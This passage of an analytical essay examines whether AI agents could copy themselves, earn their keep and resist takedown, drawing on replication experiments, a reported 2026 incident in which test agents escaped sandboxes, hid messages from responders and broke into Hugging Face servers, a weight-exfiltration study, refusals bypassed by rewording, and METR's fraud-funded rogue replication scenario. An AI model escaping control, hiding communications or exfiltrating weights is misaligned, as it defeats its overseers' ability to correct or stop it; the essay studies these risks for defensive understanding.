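The researchers planted the weaknesses in these experiments, as a security expert, O'Reilly, points out about Palisade's in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He adds that malware has copied itself for decades, though as far as he knew nobody had done it in the wild with a locally run language model. Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were easy, had none of the defences of a well-run company, and stored login details where real sites rarely do. The Toronto network was also a worst case because every machine could reach every other, and Guan and colleagues write that even basic partitions would have limited the worm substantially.

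So the 81% and 62% figures don't estimate the odds of success against a real company. The figures for what happens after a break-in are more likely to hold for real systems, since moving weights and starting a model work much the same way on any machine that can run them. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude got into the systems of real organisations during a test that should have had no internet access. Common Dreams quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude used "basic techniques", which suggests that at least some real systems are about as easy to break into as the planted ones.

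A population that pays its way may not need to break into computers, because an agent with money can rent a server. It would then be in a similar position to the Fudan agents, which had a machine they were allowed to use and a copy to install. Models from 2024 could already do that. In 2025, the models tested by Black and colleagues could not pass the identity checks that some providers require or keep their copies running. The main obstacles for agents that rent servers are getting money, passing identity checks and maintaining their copies, and the hacking experiments provide little evidence about any of these.

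A stronger objection is the size of the models. Palisade's larger Qwen needed two data-centre processors, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour, and its 119 gigabytes of weights would take more than a day to send from a home connection that uploads ten megabits a second. Few machines on the internet have suitable chips. Air and colleagues think finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, though they did not test this. According to Tom's Hardware, the models that can finish the job are too large for household devices.

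But this limits where a copy can run, and the limit is loosening. The 27-billion-weight Qwen, which did better than the larger Qwen, runs on a single processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. It would also fit on a high-end home graphics card. The Toronto worm needed only a few machines with good chips to serve all the others. An agent that steadily earned a few dozen dollars a day could rent the smaller Qwen's processor, though OpenLife's agents never came close to earning that.

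Copying also leaves traces. The Toronto worm made hundreds of calls to its model for every target and behaved in ways that monitoring software could recognise. It took about five days to reach half the network, which is slow for a worm, and Guan and colleagues say this gives defenders more time. Palisade's agents moved huge files and put sudden loads on expensive chips. But Air and colleagues point out that large transfers are routine at companies that run AI, and that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies took a median of ten days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant.

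The experiments don't show how much the traces would help defenders, because none of them included anyone trying to stop the agents. The Toronto team deliberately gave its worm no means of hiding, and no defender was looking for it. Palisade has built a public simulator that extrapolates from the success rates in its experiments to the whole internet, but agents' success at making copies doesn't show whether defenders could keep up with the copies.

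The agents were told to copy themselves, but this doesn't weaken the evidence that they can, since a test of that ability has to get them to try. The danger also remains, because people may release such agents on purpose. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts worry less about AI running wild on its own than about criminals using agents to automate known techniques. Air and colleagues also treat deliberate release as the case with fewer barriers.

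Refusals offer little protection against such a person. The larger Qwen refused 62% of Palisade's first-step prompts, often citing a lack of authorisation, but it did so inconsistently, and rewording the prompts got past the refusals. Anyone with an open model's weights can also train it not to refuse.

### When nobody asks

The explicit instruction does matter for the other question, whether agents copy themselves unasked. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes the most systematic test. Agents were put in charge of an online question-answering service on a cluster of servers, and each had to keep the response time below 50 milliseconds as the number of users changed. Nobody mentioned replication. The service was the agent itself, so when a surge of users slowed it down, the agent could respond by starting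 more copies of itself.

Making some copies was the sensible response, so the researchers counted the share of trials in which an agent made more than the task required, with ten trials per model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 restored the service every time and never overshot. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o each overshot once, and OpenAI's o4-mini six times. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights overshot in all ten trials and made 66 copies, compared with 20 for each Claude model. GPT-4o made 38 copies despite overshooting only once, which suggests that it made far more than it needed in that trial.

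Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models and conclude that more than half have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication under operational pressure. That wording is too strong for the load test. The agents had permission to add capacity, the cluster's ordinary software did the copying for them, and every copy stayed on machines that the operator controlled and could switch off. An agent that orders seven servers when three would do is wasteful, but it has not escaped, and nothing in the load test shows that agents added capacity in order to persist.

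Variants of the test support the same conclusion. When the researchers forbade the agents to use more of the cluster's resources, o4-mini stopped overshooting entirely, while one Qwen model still overshot in seven of ten trials. Claude Sonnet 4 kept making the copies the task needed despite the ban. Adding a threat of shutdown did not make any of the four retested models overshoot more often, and two overshot less often. If a drive to survive had caused the extra copies, the threat should have increased them.

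A threat of shutdown also led to copying in one of Pan and colleagues' experiments. An agent working on an unrelated task came across a notice that the old version of the system was about to be shut down for good, and in some runs it copied itself to another machine without being told to. But the researchers had written the notice, and according to the text in *Self-replication AI already can do it* (2025), it gave "self-replication risk" as the reason for the shutdown, so the agent had already been shown the idea of copying itself.

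In a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others, cited by Air and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to exfiltrate its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, it did so in 0.5%. Agents will sometimes copy themselves unasked in situations that researchers have designed to elicit this. Air and colleagues also report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as the success rate of models told to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

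The incidents of July 2026 tested this by accident. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not try to copy their weights. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic stressed that Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of the company's own incidents, and that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. These are the companies' own accounts of a handful of cases, but in each case the agents were already inside other people's machines.

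Air and colleagues expect the inclination to grow. Companies are training agents on longer and longer tasks, which may reward agents that protect themselves and gather resources. The evidence so far neither confirms this nor rules it out. But a self-sustaining population could arise without that inclination. In Palisade's chain across four machines, each agent sent the next the prompt researchers had written for the first, so one human instruction was enough for every later copy.

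## Can an AI agent earn enough to pay for itself?

Nobody has yet documented an AI agent that covered its costs for long by selling goods or work. Agents that run real shops lose money, and on real freelance projects the best agent produces work a client would accept about one time in six. For some kinds of desk work, though, running costs are already tiny, and the harder part is finding paying customers.

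### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues write the condition as an inequality. Over a chosen period, such as a week, an agent supports itself if its expected revenue $R$ is at least as large as its costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

An agent has to pay for inference, outside tools and services, rented servers and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts. Failed attempts can cost more than everything else. If each attempt costs $c$ and customers accept a share $p$ of attempts, the agent must charge an average of at least $c/p$ per job sold to break even. For example, an agent that succeeds one time in five must charge at least five times the cost of a single attempt.

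Qu and colleagues cite a developer named Benavides, who reported on LinkedIn that an agent had written and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also cite MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, which puts the running cost of its M2.5 model at about $1 an hour. At that rate, running the agent for all 168 hours of the week would cost $168 and leave $32. At $2 an hour it would cost $336 and lose $136. To break even, the agent would have to do the same work in 100 hours and shut down for the rest of the week.

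Neither figure is very reliable. The $200 comes from one person's report of one week's earnings, at about ten cents a post, and nobody has shown that a second week paid as well. The $1 is the seller's estimate for certain configurations. The two figures also describe different systems, so the $32 profit is only an illustration, and no agent is known to have made it.

Even if both figures held, one week without income would cost the agent $168, more than its surplus from five good weeks. An agent with little in reserve could therefore run out of money even if it were profitable on average.

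### Getting paid without a bank

An agent with no owner cannot open a bank account, so it would have to rely on its cryptocurrency wallet. Card fees are also too high for very small purchases. A card processor charges at least 30 cents per payment, while an agent might pay a tenth of a cent for one piece of inference, so the fee would be 300 times the price (Xu, 2026, *The Agent Economy*). Some blockchain networks settle such payments for a fraction of a cent. An agent could also avoid most of these fees by buying credit in advance, as many customers of model companies already do.

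Companies have begun to build payment protocols, which are shared rules that let one program pay another. One of them, x402, comes from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and is named after a web status code that means "Payment Required". When an agent requests something from a server, such as an answer from a model, the server replies with that code, a price and a wallet address. The agent signs a payment with its wallet's secret key, usually in stablecoins, and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server checks the payment and sends what the agent requested.

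Google's protocol, AP2, is for agents that shop on someone's behalf. The person first signs a mandate, a digital statement of what the agent may buy, which the seller can check. Qu and colleagues cite both AP2 and x402 as ways for machines to pay without human involvement, but AP2 requires a person's signature, so x402 better suits an agent with no owner. Such an agent could already buy inference through OpenRouter, which resells many companies' models and accepts cryptocurrency. Some cloud providers accept it too.

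Earning money is harder for an agent than spending it, because most people who hire a freelancer or buy from a shop pay by card or bank transfer, often through a platform that sends the money to a named account. In Sweden, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, almost every step of doing business requires BankID, an app tied to a citizen's identity number, and the AI manager of a Stockholm café could not get a BankID. Without a human partner, an agent is largely limited to customers who will pay in cryptocurrency, who are a small part of the market.

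### How much freelance work can agents do?

The best measure of agents' earning power is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from 240 paid freelance projects, including 3D models, floor plans, videos and web apps. Experts compare each agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. In 2025 the best agent, Manus, did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, based on 218 of the projects. Companies have released stronger models since.

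These results also allow a rough estimate of income. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the professionals charged a mean of $632.60 per project and a median of $200. Multiplying the pass rate by the mean price gives the average pay per attempt, assuming clients pay agents as much as people and agents do equally well on cheap and expensive projects. The testers capped what each agent could spend per project.

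| Agent | Projects passed | Spending cap per project | Pay per attempt at the mean price | Pay per attempt at the median price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $30 | $16 | $5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $40 | $13 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $53 | $17 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 | $32 |

Agents that spent the full cap would lose money in nearly every case. But the testers set the caps high enough that most projects would finish below them, so at the mean price some agents may have come close to breaking even. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so an agent might do better by bidding only on large projects, provided its costs did not rise in proportion.

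In practice the agents would earn less than the table suggests. Scale Labs left out projects that need direct contact with the client, but a freelancer has to win the job, agree on the brief and deal with complaints. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

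The Center for AI Safety found that agents also tend to overrate their own work. This makes it harder for them to choose jobs they can do. When the Center built an AI judge to replace human judges, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the true share. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the client needed was a crude, untextured shape. An agent that screened its work with a judge like this would deliver a lot of work that clients reject, and its ratings would suffer.

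### Real shops run by AI

To run a business, an agent must find customers as well as serve them. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests AI agents by having them run real businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's expansion from one vending machine to shops and cafés within about a year.

Its San Francisco shop opened in April 2026 with $100,000 and an agent called Luna in charge of stock, prices and staff. After five months it had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), and just over $60,000 of the starting money was left. Andon Labs owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the model alone, so inference used up the equivalent of every dollar of sales before any rent, wages or stock. The rent is $7,500 a month. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, and approved every request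 for time off, including some that forced the shop to close. (Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* has the shop down $62,000 a month earlier, which may confuse the money lost with the money left.)

The Stockholm café did worse. Its agent, Mona, started in March with 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, and less than three months later a screen on the wall showed 18,486 kronor left (Nextgov/FCW, *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, 2026). Mona once ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. ynet reports that spending became more careful after Andon Labs replaced Google's Gemini with GPT-5.5. The café was still not making a profit in November. On most days it had fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days inference cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*,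 2026).

A self-sustaining agent would be unlikely to open a café. It could sell something digital and avoid paying for rent, staff and ingredients, but it would still have to pay for inference. Luna's inference cost about $130 a day, which is more than many one-person online businesses take in.

### Tests that count both income and cost

Qu and colleagues complained in April 2026 that researchers lacked tests measuring an agent's revenue and costs together. Some now exist, but all use simulated customers.

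The most favorable results come from *ClawWork*, a project started in February 2026 by HKUDS, a research group at the University of Hong Kong. Each agent gets $10, pays for all its inference and earns money by completing office tasks in 44 occupations. The best one finished with $19,916 after spending $8.70. But no client paid any of this. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, scored each piece of work between 0 and 1, and the program credited the agent with that score multiplied by what a person would have earned for the estimated hours. The best agent's average score was about 62%, and a real client might well pay nothing for work of that quality.

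The cost figures are more reliable, because ClawWork takes them from the model companies' billing data. If real clients had paid only 1% of what the program credited, the agent would still have earned $199 and spent $8.70 on inference. For written office work, then, finding clients and getting work accepted are now bigger obstacles than the cost of inference.

Simulated businesses are harder. In *RetailBench* (2026), agents manage a shop for up to 180 days. Even in each model's best run, the shops lasted 107 days on average, and only two models reached the end. The richest shop, run by GPT-5.5, finished with a net worth of 24,351, compared with 131,510 for a near-ideal policy. Agents can therefore keep a simulated shop open for months while pricing and stocking it badly.

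Simulations can also make running costs look too low. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six AI-run firms trade coffee for 90 simulated days at a total cost of $124, or about 23 cents per firm per day. Luna cost more than 500 times as much per day. The models and the work were different, but a real shop also runs around the clock, and the agent has to deal with emails, security cameras and late employees.

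### Competition pushes pay towards cost

Even if agents learn to find paying work, competition could keep their earnings low. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball predicts that many will take gigs on platforms such as Upwork and bid the price down until the work provides only "subsistence". An agent can keep lowering its bid as long as the job pays more than it costs to do. If many similar agents compete, the price will therefore settle near the running cost of the cheapest one that does the work well enough. That agent would roughly break even, so it could survive but not save for a copy, and any agent with slightly higher costs would run out of money.

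An agent without a sponsor is at a disadvantage in such a contest. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that Anthropic's margin on Fable inference is probably above 80% this year. At an 80% margin, inference that sells for a dollar costs the seller 20 cents, so a model company could run its own agents and underbid any agent that pays the retail price. An agent can avoid that margin by running an open-weight model on a rented processor, but that model is usually weaker.

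An agent also competes with its own clients, who can use AI themselves. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's management has acknowledged a clear drop in contracts worth $500 or less, many of them for simple translations or posters. Entry-level projects on the platform fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. The median project in the Remote Labor Index is also worth $500 or less, so clients are paying for fewer of the jobs an agent could most easily do. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the first quarter, but their average pay fell by 13%.

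An AI agent with no work history would find it easier to win freelance work than it once would have, but mainly by charging less. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports their finding that, in the fields most exposed to AI, a freelancer's education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

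Prices may not be falling for all work. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. However, OpenAI has an interest in that finding, and Huxiu notes that clients ask for expert experience in nearly half of the AI-related IT projects.

Agents might also refuse to compete on price. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), eleven models played merchants bidding for simulated customers, and profit depended more on the margin per sale than on how many bids a model won. One model won more than two-thirds of its bids but made less than Opus 4.6, which earned more per sale. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. A cartel works in a simulation with a few sellers, but on an open platform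 any human freelancer or company agent outside the cartel could undercut it.

### Better AI may make computing dearer

Running costs could also rise. Patel argues that smarter AI makes each processor more valuable, because whoever rents it can earn more with it. If a model as good as a human software engineer could run on one H100, a common data-centre chip, then at today's salaries that chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, about fifteen times the present market price. An agent that needed one H100 full-time would then have to earn about $4,800 a week instead of about $320.

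Patel thinks the supply of computing capacity will be slow to respond to high prices. AI companies' capacity grows about threefold a year, while Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold. The growth in capacity comes from better chips (1.4 times), new factories (1.2 times) and production lines switched over from other devices (1.8 times), and the switching of lines will reach its limit around the end of 2027.

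Under this argument, chips become expensive because agents on the best models can earn enough to pay for them. Agents on weaker models would then struggle to cover their costs, because those models use more chip time to get the same result. This includes most agents running open-weight models, which are the only agents that no model company can cut off. An agent could cover its costs by renting a leading model, but the company that provides the model could then close its account.

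Patel, who wrote the piece in two hours, acknowledges that millions of artificial engineers might lower the value of each one, and that past predictions of lasting scarcity have often been wrong. One reader objected that Chinese open-weight models offer similar services at a fraction of the cost. Another objected that the $250,000 could fall to $50,000 once coding agents had taken over the work, though that would still be about three times today's price.

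The price of a chip-hour can also rise while the price of a finished job falls. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage will raise the price of the most capable models, but that small, cheap models will quickly match today's best ones. This would help an agent doing simple work, but it would also help every agent competing with it.

### One narrow niche may be enough

Qu and colleagues accept that an agent's running costs may exceed its income for now, but they argue that it needs only one kind of work that pays, or occasional profitable periods, to support itself. They argue that these opportunities will become more common as models become more efficient.

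This is a good reply to the Remote Labor Index, whose 15.8% pass rate is an average over very different kinds of work. In the first round of tests, the few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. An agent that did only those jobs would pass more often than the average and waste less on retries.

The reply is a weaker answer to the problem of competition. If an agent can discover a profitable niche, other agents can too, and the profit will shrink as they arrive. The agent must then find another niche, which OpenLife's agents were bad at. It is more likely that a person would pick a niche already known to be profitable, set up the agent to work in it and then walk away. That agent could support itself until the niche stopped being profitable.

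It might even survive for a while afterwards. An idle agent uses no inference, and a small rented server costs around $5 a month. With $500 saved, an agent could keep its files online for more than eight years if it spent almost nothing on occasionally checking for work.

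## How large could one grow, and could it be shut down?

An agent that sits idle on a cheap server could last for years if nobody removes it. But hosting companies close accounts, owners clean infected machines and police seize servers, so a population has to replace its losses. Qu and colleagues make this their test for Level 3, which requires new copies to start faster than defenders take old ones down.

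### Spawning against takedown

Suppose that each running copy starts new copies at a steady daily rate, $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$, and that defenders remove copies at a steady daily rate, $\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$. A population that begins with $N_0$ copies then has, after $t$ days,

$$N(t) = N_0\, e^{(\lambda_{\text{spawn}} - \lambda_{\text{takedown}})\,t}$$

The example below follows 100 copies for 30 days, assuming that the population doubles every four days when nobody interferes. Nobody has measured a doubling time for agents outside a laboratory. Doubling every four days corresponds to a spawn rate of $\ln 2/4$, or 0.173 a day, so each copy starts a new one about every six days.

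| Takedown rate per day | Average life of a copy | Copies after 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no limit | about 18,000 |
| 0.07 | 14 days | about 2,300 |
| 0.10 | 10 days | about 900 |
| 0.173 | 5.8 days | 100 |
| 0.20 | 5 days | about 45 |

The population holds steady if defenders remove half of any batch of copies within four days, the time the population would otherwise take to double. Near that point, small differences in the removal rate have large effects. At a rate of 0.10 a day, the population grows ninefold in a month, and at 0.20 it shrinks by more than half.

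The second row roughly describes companies in 2023, which took a median of ten days to notice an intruder, according to Mandiant. Even if defenders removed every copy the moment they noticed it, half the copies would last at least ten days, and the population would grow more than twentyfold in a month. Agents on rented servers may be harder to catch, because they are paying customers and the hosting company has no particular reason to look for them.

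At 0.20 a day, defenders would have to keep up the effort for almost six months to get from 100 copies down to one. If they relaxed before then, the population would start growing again.

Chance matters too when there are only a few copies. In the standard version of this model, where copies start and are removed at random, a lineage that begins with one copy dies out with probability $\lambda_{\text{takedown}}/\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$. At a takedown rate of 0.10, that probability is 58%, but it falls to 0.4% if the lineage begins with ten copies. So most single releases might die out unnoticed, but someone who could afford ten copies, or several attempts, would probably start a lineage that survives.

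### Where the machines run out

The formula's biggest omission is an upper limit. If nobody removes copies, it turns 100 agents into almost 600 million in 90 days, and each would need somewhere to run. Agents that carry their own model would run out of powerful processors to rent or break into, and agents that buy inference would be limited by what model companies have and are willing to sell them.

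A simple correction lets the spawn rate fall as the machines fill up. If the agents can reach $K$ machines, and a machine that defenders have cleaned can be captured or rented again, the population stops growing at

$$N^{*} = K\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\text{takedown}}}{\lambda_{\text{spawn}}}\right)$$

With 2,000 machines in reach, the population settles at about 850 copies if the takedown rate is 0.10 and about 270 if it is 0.15. A takedown rate too low to end a population can therefore still keep it small. If owners also fix the weakness that let the agents in, the number of machines in reach, $K$, falls.

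Palisade's public simulator leaves out this correction. According to The Decoder, it uses the success rates and copying times from Palisade's experiments, has each copy go on to make more, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Opus grew from one copy to 13,000 within twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. At that rate, another twelve hours would produce 169 million copies, almost certainly more than there are data-centre processors to run them.

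The 13,000 is an upper limit for other reasons as well. The success rates come from machines that the researchers had made easy to break into, and the simulation has no defenders, so its takedown rate is zero. It also assumes that every copy in the chain is Opus, though in the experiments Opus made copies of Qwen, which succeeded far less often. The simulation does show that installation time is unlikely to be what limits a population's growth, because finding the next machine would take longer.

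A population that pays its own way can grow only as fast as its income allows. Suppose a copy rents a processor for a dollar an hour and its parent gives it the first week's rent, $168. To launch a copy every 5.8 days, which would double the population about every four days, the parent has to earn $29 a day beyond the $24 it spends on its own processor. That comes to about $370 a week, nearly twice what Benavides's blogging agent reportedly made in its one documented week. A population that earned its money legally would probably double over months, if at all, and defenders could keep up with that without rushing. A four-day doubling time is more plausible for agents that steal computing power or make their money through crime.

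The formula also treats each removal as a separate event, but in practice copies share a hosting company, a wallet, a model provider or a flaw in the framework. A single decision by one company could therefore remove most of a population in an afternoon. Dean Ball expects copies to avoid this by using different hosts and models. In Hyperdimensional, he describes swarms that mix models from rival companies and run on dozens of cloud providers, which would make them extremely hard to dismantle.

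### METR's estimate

METR made the best-known attempt to judge the possible scale in November 2024, using a scenario it called rogue replication. First, someone publishes, leaks or steals a capable model's weights. Agents running that model then need income. METR pointed out that they could join the existing criminal economy instead of winning customers from honest businesses. One example is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to send a payment. The agents spend the proceeds on processors, which they scatter over many small hidden clusters so that a raid on one doesn't expose the rest.

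METR found no decisive barrier at any of these steps and thought a population could possibly do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

The lower end of that range is easier to believe than the upper. If the agents took $100 million a year from fraud, they could rent about 6,000 H100 processors at the present price of about $320 a week each. A million processors would cost more than $16 billion a year, which would be hard to steal without being noticed. One processor can serve several agents at once, so the agents might not need a million, but they would still need a large criminal business.

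Researchers at METR disagreed about how much the threat mattered. Agents of roughly human ability would probably be hard to eliminate completely, even if governments made a serious effort. But they could survive without doing large-scale damage. They would have to compete for chips with companies that own vastly more of them, and authorities could probably obstruct buying or renting chips more easily than any other step. Once governments took the threat seriously, they would also watch chip sales more closely, so the agents' position would tend to get worse with time.

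METR gave rogue replication lower priority and put more effort into other dangers, such as AI that speeds up AI research. The argument for this is that a company's own agents start with the best models and an enormous supply of processors, so they could become dangerous without leaving the company's computers.

Some of METR's steps look easier than they did in 2024. Agents can now break into machines and set up working models on them, and Palisade Research found that a successful copy can make another. The first step doesn't require stealing a model if publicly released models are good enough, and OpenAI expects open models to match the hacking abilities of its own research models soon. There has been much less progress on the income step. No agent is known to have supported itself by honest work, and nobody has documented a population that supports itself by fraud.

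The evidence on hiding is mixed, and most of it comes from one incident.

### How OpenAI shut down its own agents

When its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI still had everything it needed to stop them: the machines, the logs and the only copies of the main model's weights. Stopping them still took weeks, and the dates in OpenAI's technical report show why.

The agents worked in closed test environments, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. In May they began leaving notes for one another there, and by 26 May they had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the network, and the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory out. The responders found unauthorised administrator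 access, took the service offline and rebuilt it, which also wiped the agents' message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

By the next day the agents were back on the internet and had rebuilt the message board, this time by writing their messages as folder names. The clean-up had removed what the agents had built but left them free to start again.

From 11 to 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its data was affected, not yet knowing that its own agents were the intruders.

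An alert on 19 July started the investigation that made the connection. The same day, agents running a different research model came across key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to make themselves administrators again. Later agents can use what an earlier agent found even if that agent is no longer running.

OpenAI then shut things down in stages. On 20 July responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and blocked the test from running. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down every job using that family of research models and locked the weights away. On 25 July they stopped all training and inference on the main model and on models derived from it. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) said in an update that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers,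 but on 29 July responders found one more version still running with little traffic and shut that down too.

OpenAI took ten days from the alert to find the last running version, even though it was searching its own machines with the whole company involved. An outside defender looking for copies across rented servers would have no list of jobs to check.

The shutdown worked because OpenAI held every copy of the weights. If the agents had got a copy running elsewhere on 8 July, and the number of copies had doubled every four days, there would have been about thirteen by 23 July. Neither locking the original weights nor cutting the power to OpenAI's computers would have stopped any of them.

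OpenAI's first statement described these agents as fixated on solving the test they had been set. They used their access to look for answers, not to keep themselves running. Agents with different aims might have used it to find computing power. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how an escaped population would behave, but better evidence of how defenders would respond. Several warnings reached people who could have stopped the agents, but the warnings did not look serious enough to act on.

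According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company now runs software that reads its models' written reasoning during training and tests, and pages staff when something looks dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants the shutdown to be fully automatic. It believes this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

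That is a real improvement in takedown speed, but it only works for whoever runs the model. Outsiders can't read the reasoning of an open-weight model on a stranger's machine. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

### If the copies were somewhere else

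Qu and colleagues argue that central control by cloud companies and governments, which some people expect to prevent self-sovereign agents, "affects prevalence, not existence". Agents can spread over several providers and countries, and a wallet lets them operate without depending on any single sponsor. This argument is probably right, but reducing prevalence would still help a lot. In the example with 2,000 machines, raising the takedown rate from 0.10 to 0.15 a day removed two-thirds of the population without ending it. Security teams already limit a good deal of ordinary malware without eliminating it.

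The remnant becomes a bigger problem if it sits where defenders cannot easily reach it. Suppose that 90 of the 100 copies run in countries that remove them at a rate of 0.25 a day, that the other 10 run in countries that remove them at 0.05, and that each copy spreads within its own group. The average takedown rate is 0.23, well above break-even. In the first week or so the total falls by a quarter, and defenders seem to be winning. By day 30 there are 413 copies, all but nine of them in the second group. The same thing happens within one country if a tenth of the copies are better at hiding and pass that ability on to the copies they make.

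Shutting down a population means raising the takedown rate where it is lowest, which may be in a rival state. This is why some call for countries to cooperate.

RAND, an American research organisation, tested how officials might handle that. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

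The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so a government that wrongly blamed China in the first days might alienate the country whose help it most needed.

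The players also doubted that the United States could switch off selected systems without switching off everything. The government would need information from the companies that own the networks, and much of the expertise on AI models is in private laboratories. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario supposed, and they said the country had not done the thinking needed for a plan. They found some steps worth taking whoever the attacker was, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

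RAND's researchers decided in advance that the agents were everywhere, so the players' pessimism partly reflects that choice. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. The finding that the players had no existing plan to use is more reliable than any forecast of how the crisis would go.

A government that could not get cooperation in time would have to act alone. Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND, examined three measures with worldwide reach that the United States could in theory take by itself at short notice. It could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse disabled electronics below, try to shut down the global internet, or release a specialised AI tool to fight the rogue AI. Vermeer told Vox that people put forward "wild options" like these as though they were viable.

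An electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown would do far more harm than a few thousand copies doing odd jobs or fraud. A pulse strong enough to stop the agents' processors would also threaten power supplies and hospitals. The internet has no single off switch, because thousands of separate companies and governments run its parts. A shutdown would keep the copies from earning or spreading while it lasted, but it would not erase their files, and any copy with money left could carry on when the connection came back. The specialised tool sounds the least destructive, but it would have to enter other people's machines in other countries, and its makers would need to be sure they could switch it off.

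## What would make such a population dangerous?

Whether such a drastic response could be justified depends on what the copies do. If Ines's subtitlers spread to a thousand servers and keep subtitling, the main losers are human subtitlers. But a population may change after its maker leaves it, and there may then be nobody who can correct it.

### Selection without a selector

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known case that AI systems could turn harmful without anyone intending it. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds multiply faster than others. These conditions don't require DNA, so AI agents could meet them. If they do, traits that help agents multiply will become common, whether or not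 anyone likes those traits.

Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a less careful company tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents may behave lawfully almost all the time, but they can also break the law whenever doing so would benefit them and nobody would notice. They do slightly better, so people copy them more often. Hendrycks calls the resulting behaviour selfish, meaning only that it spreads the agent at the expense of others, which requires no bad intentions.

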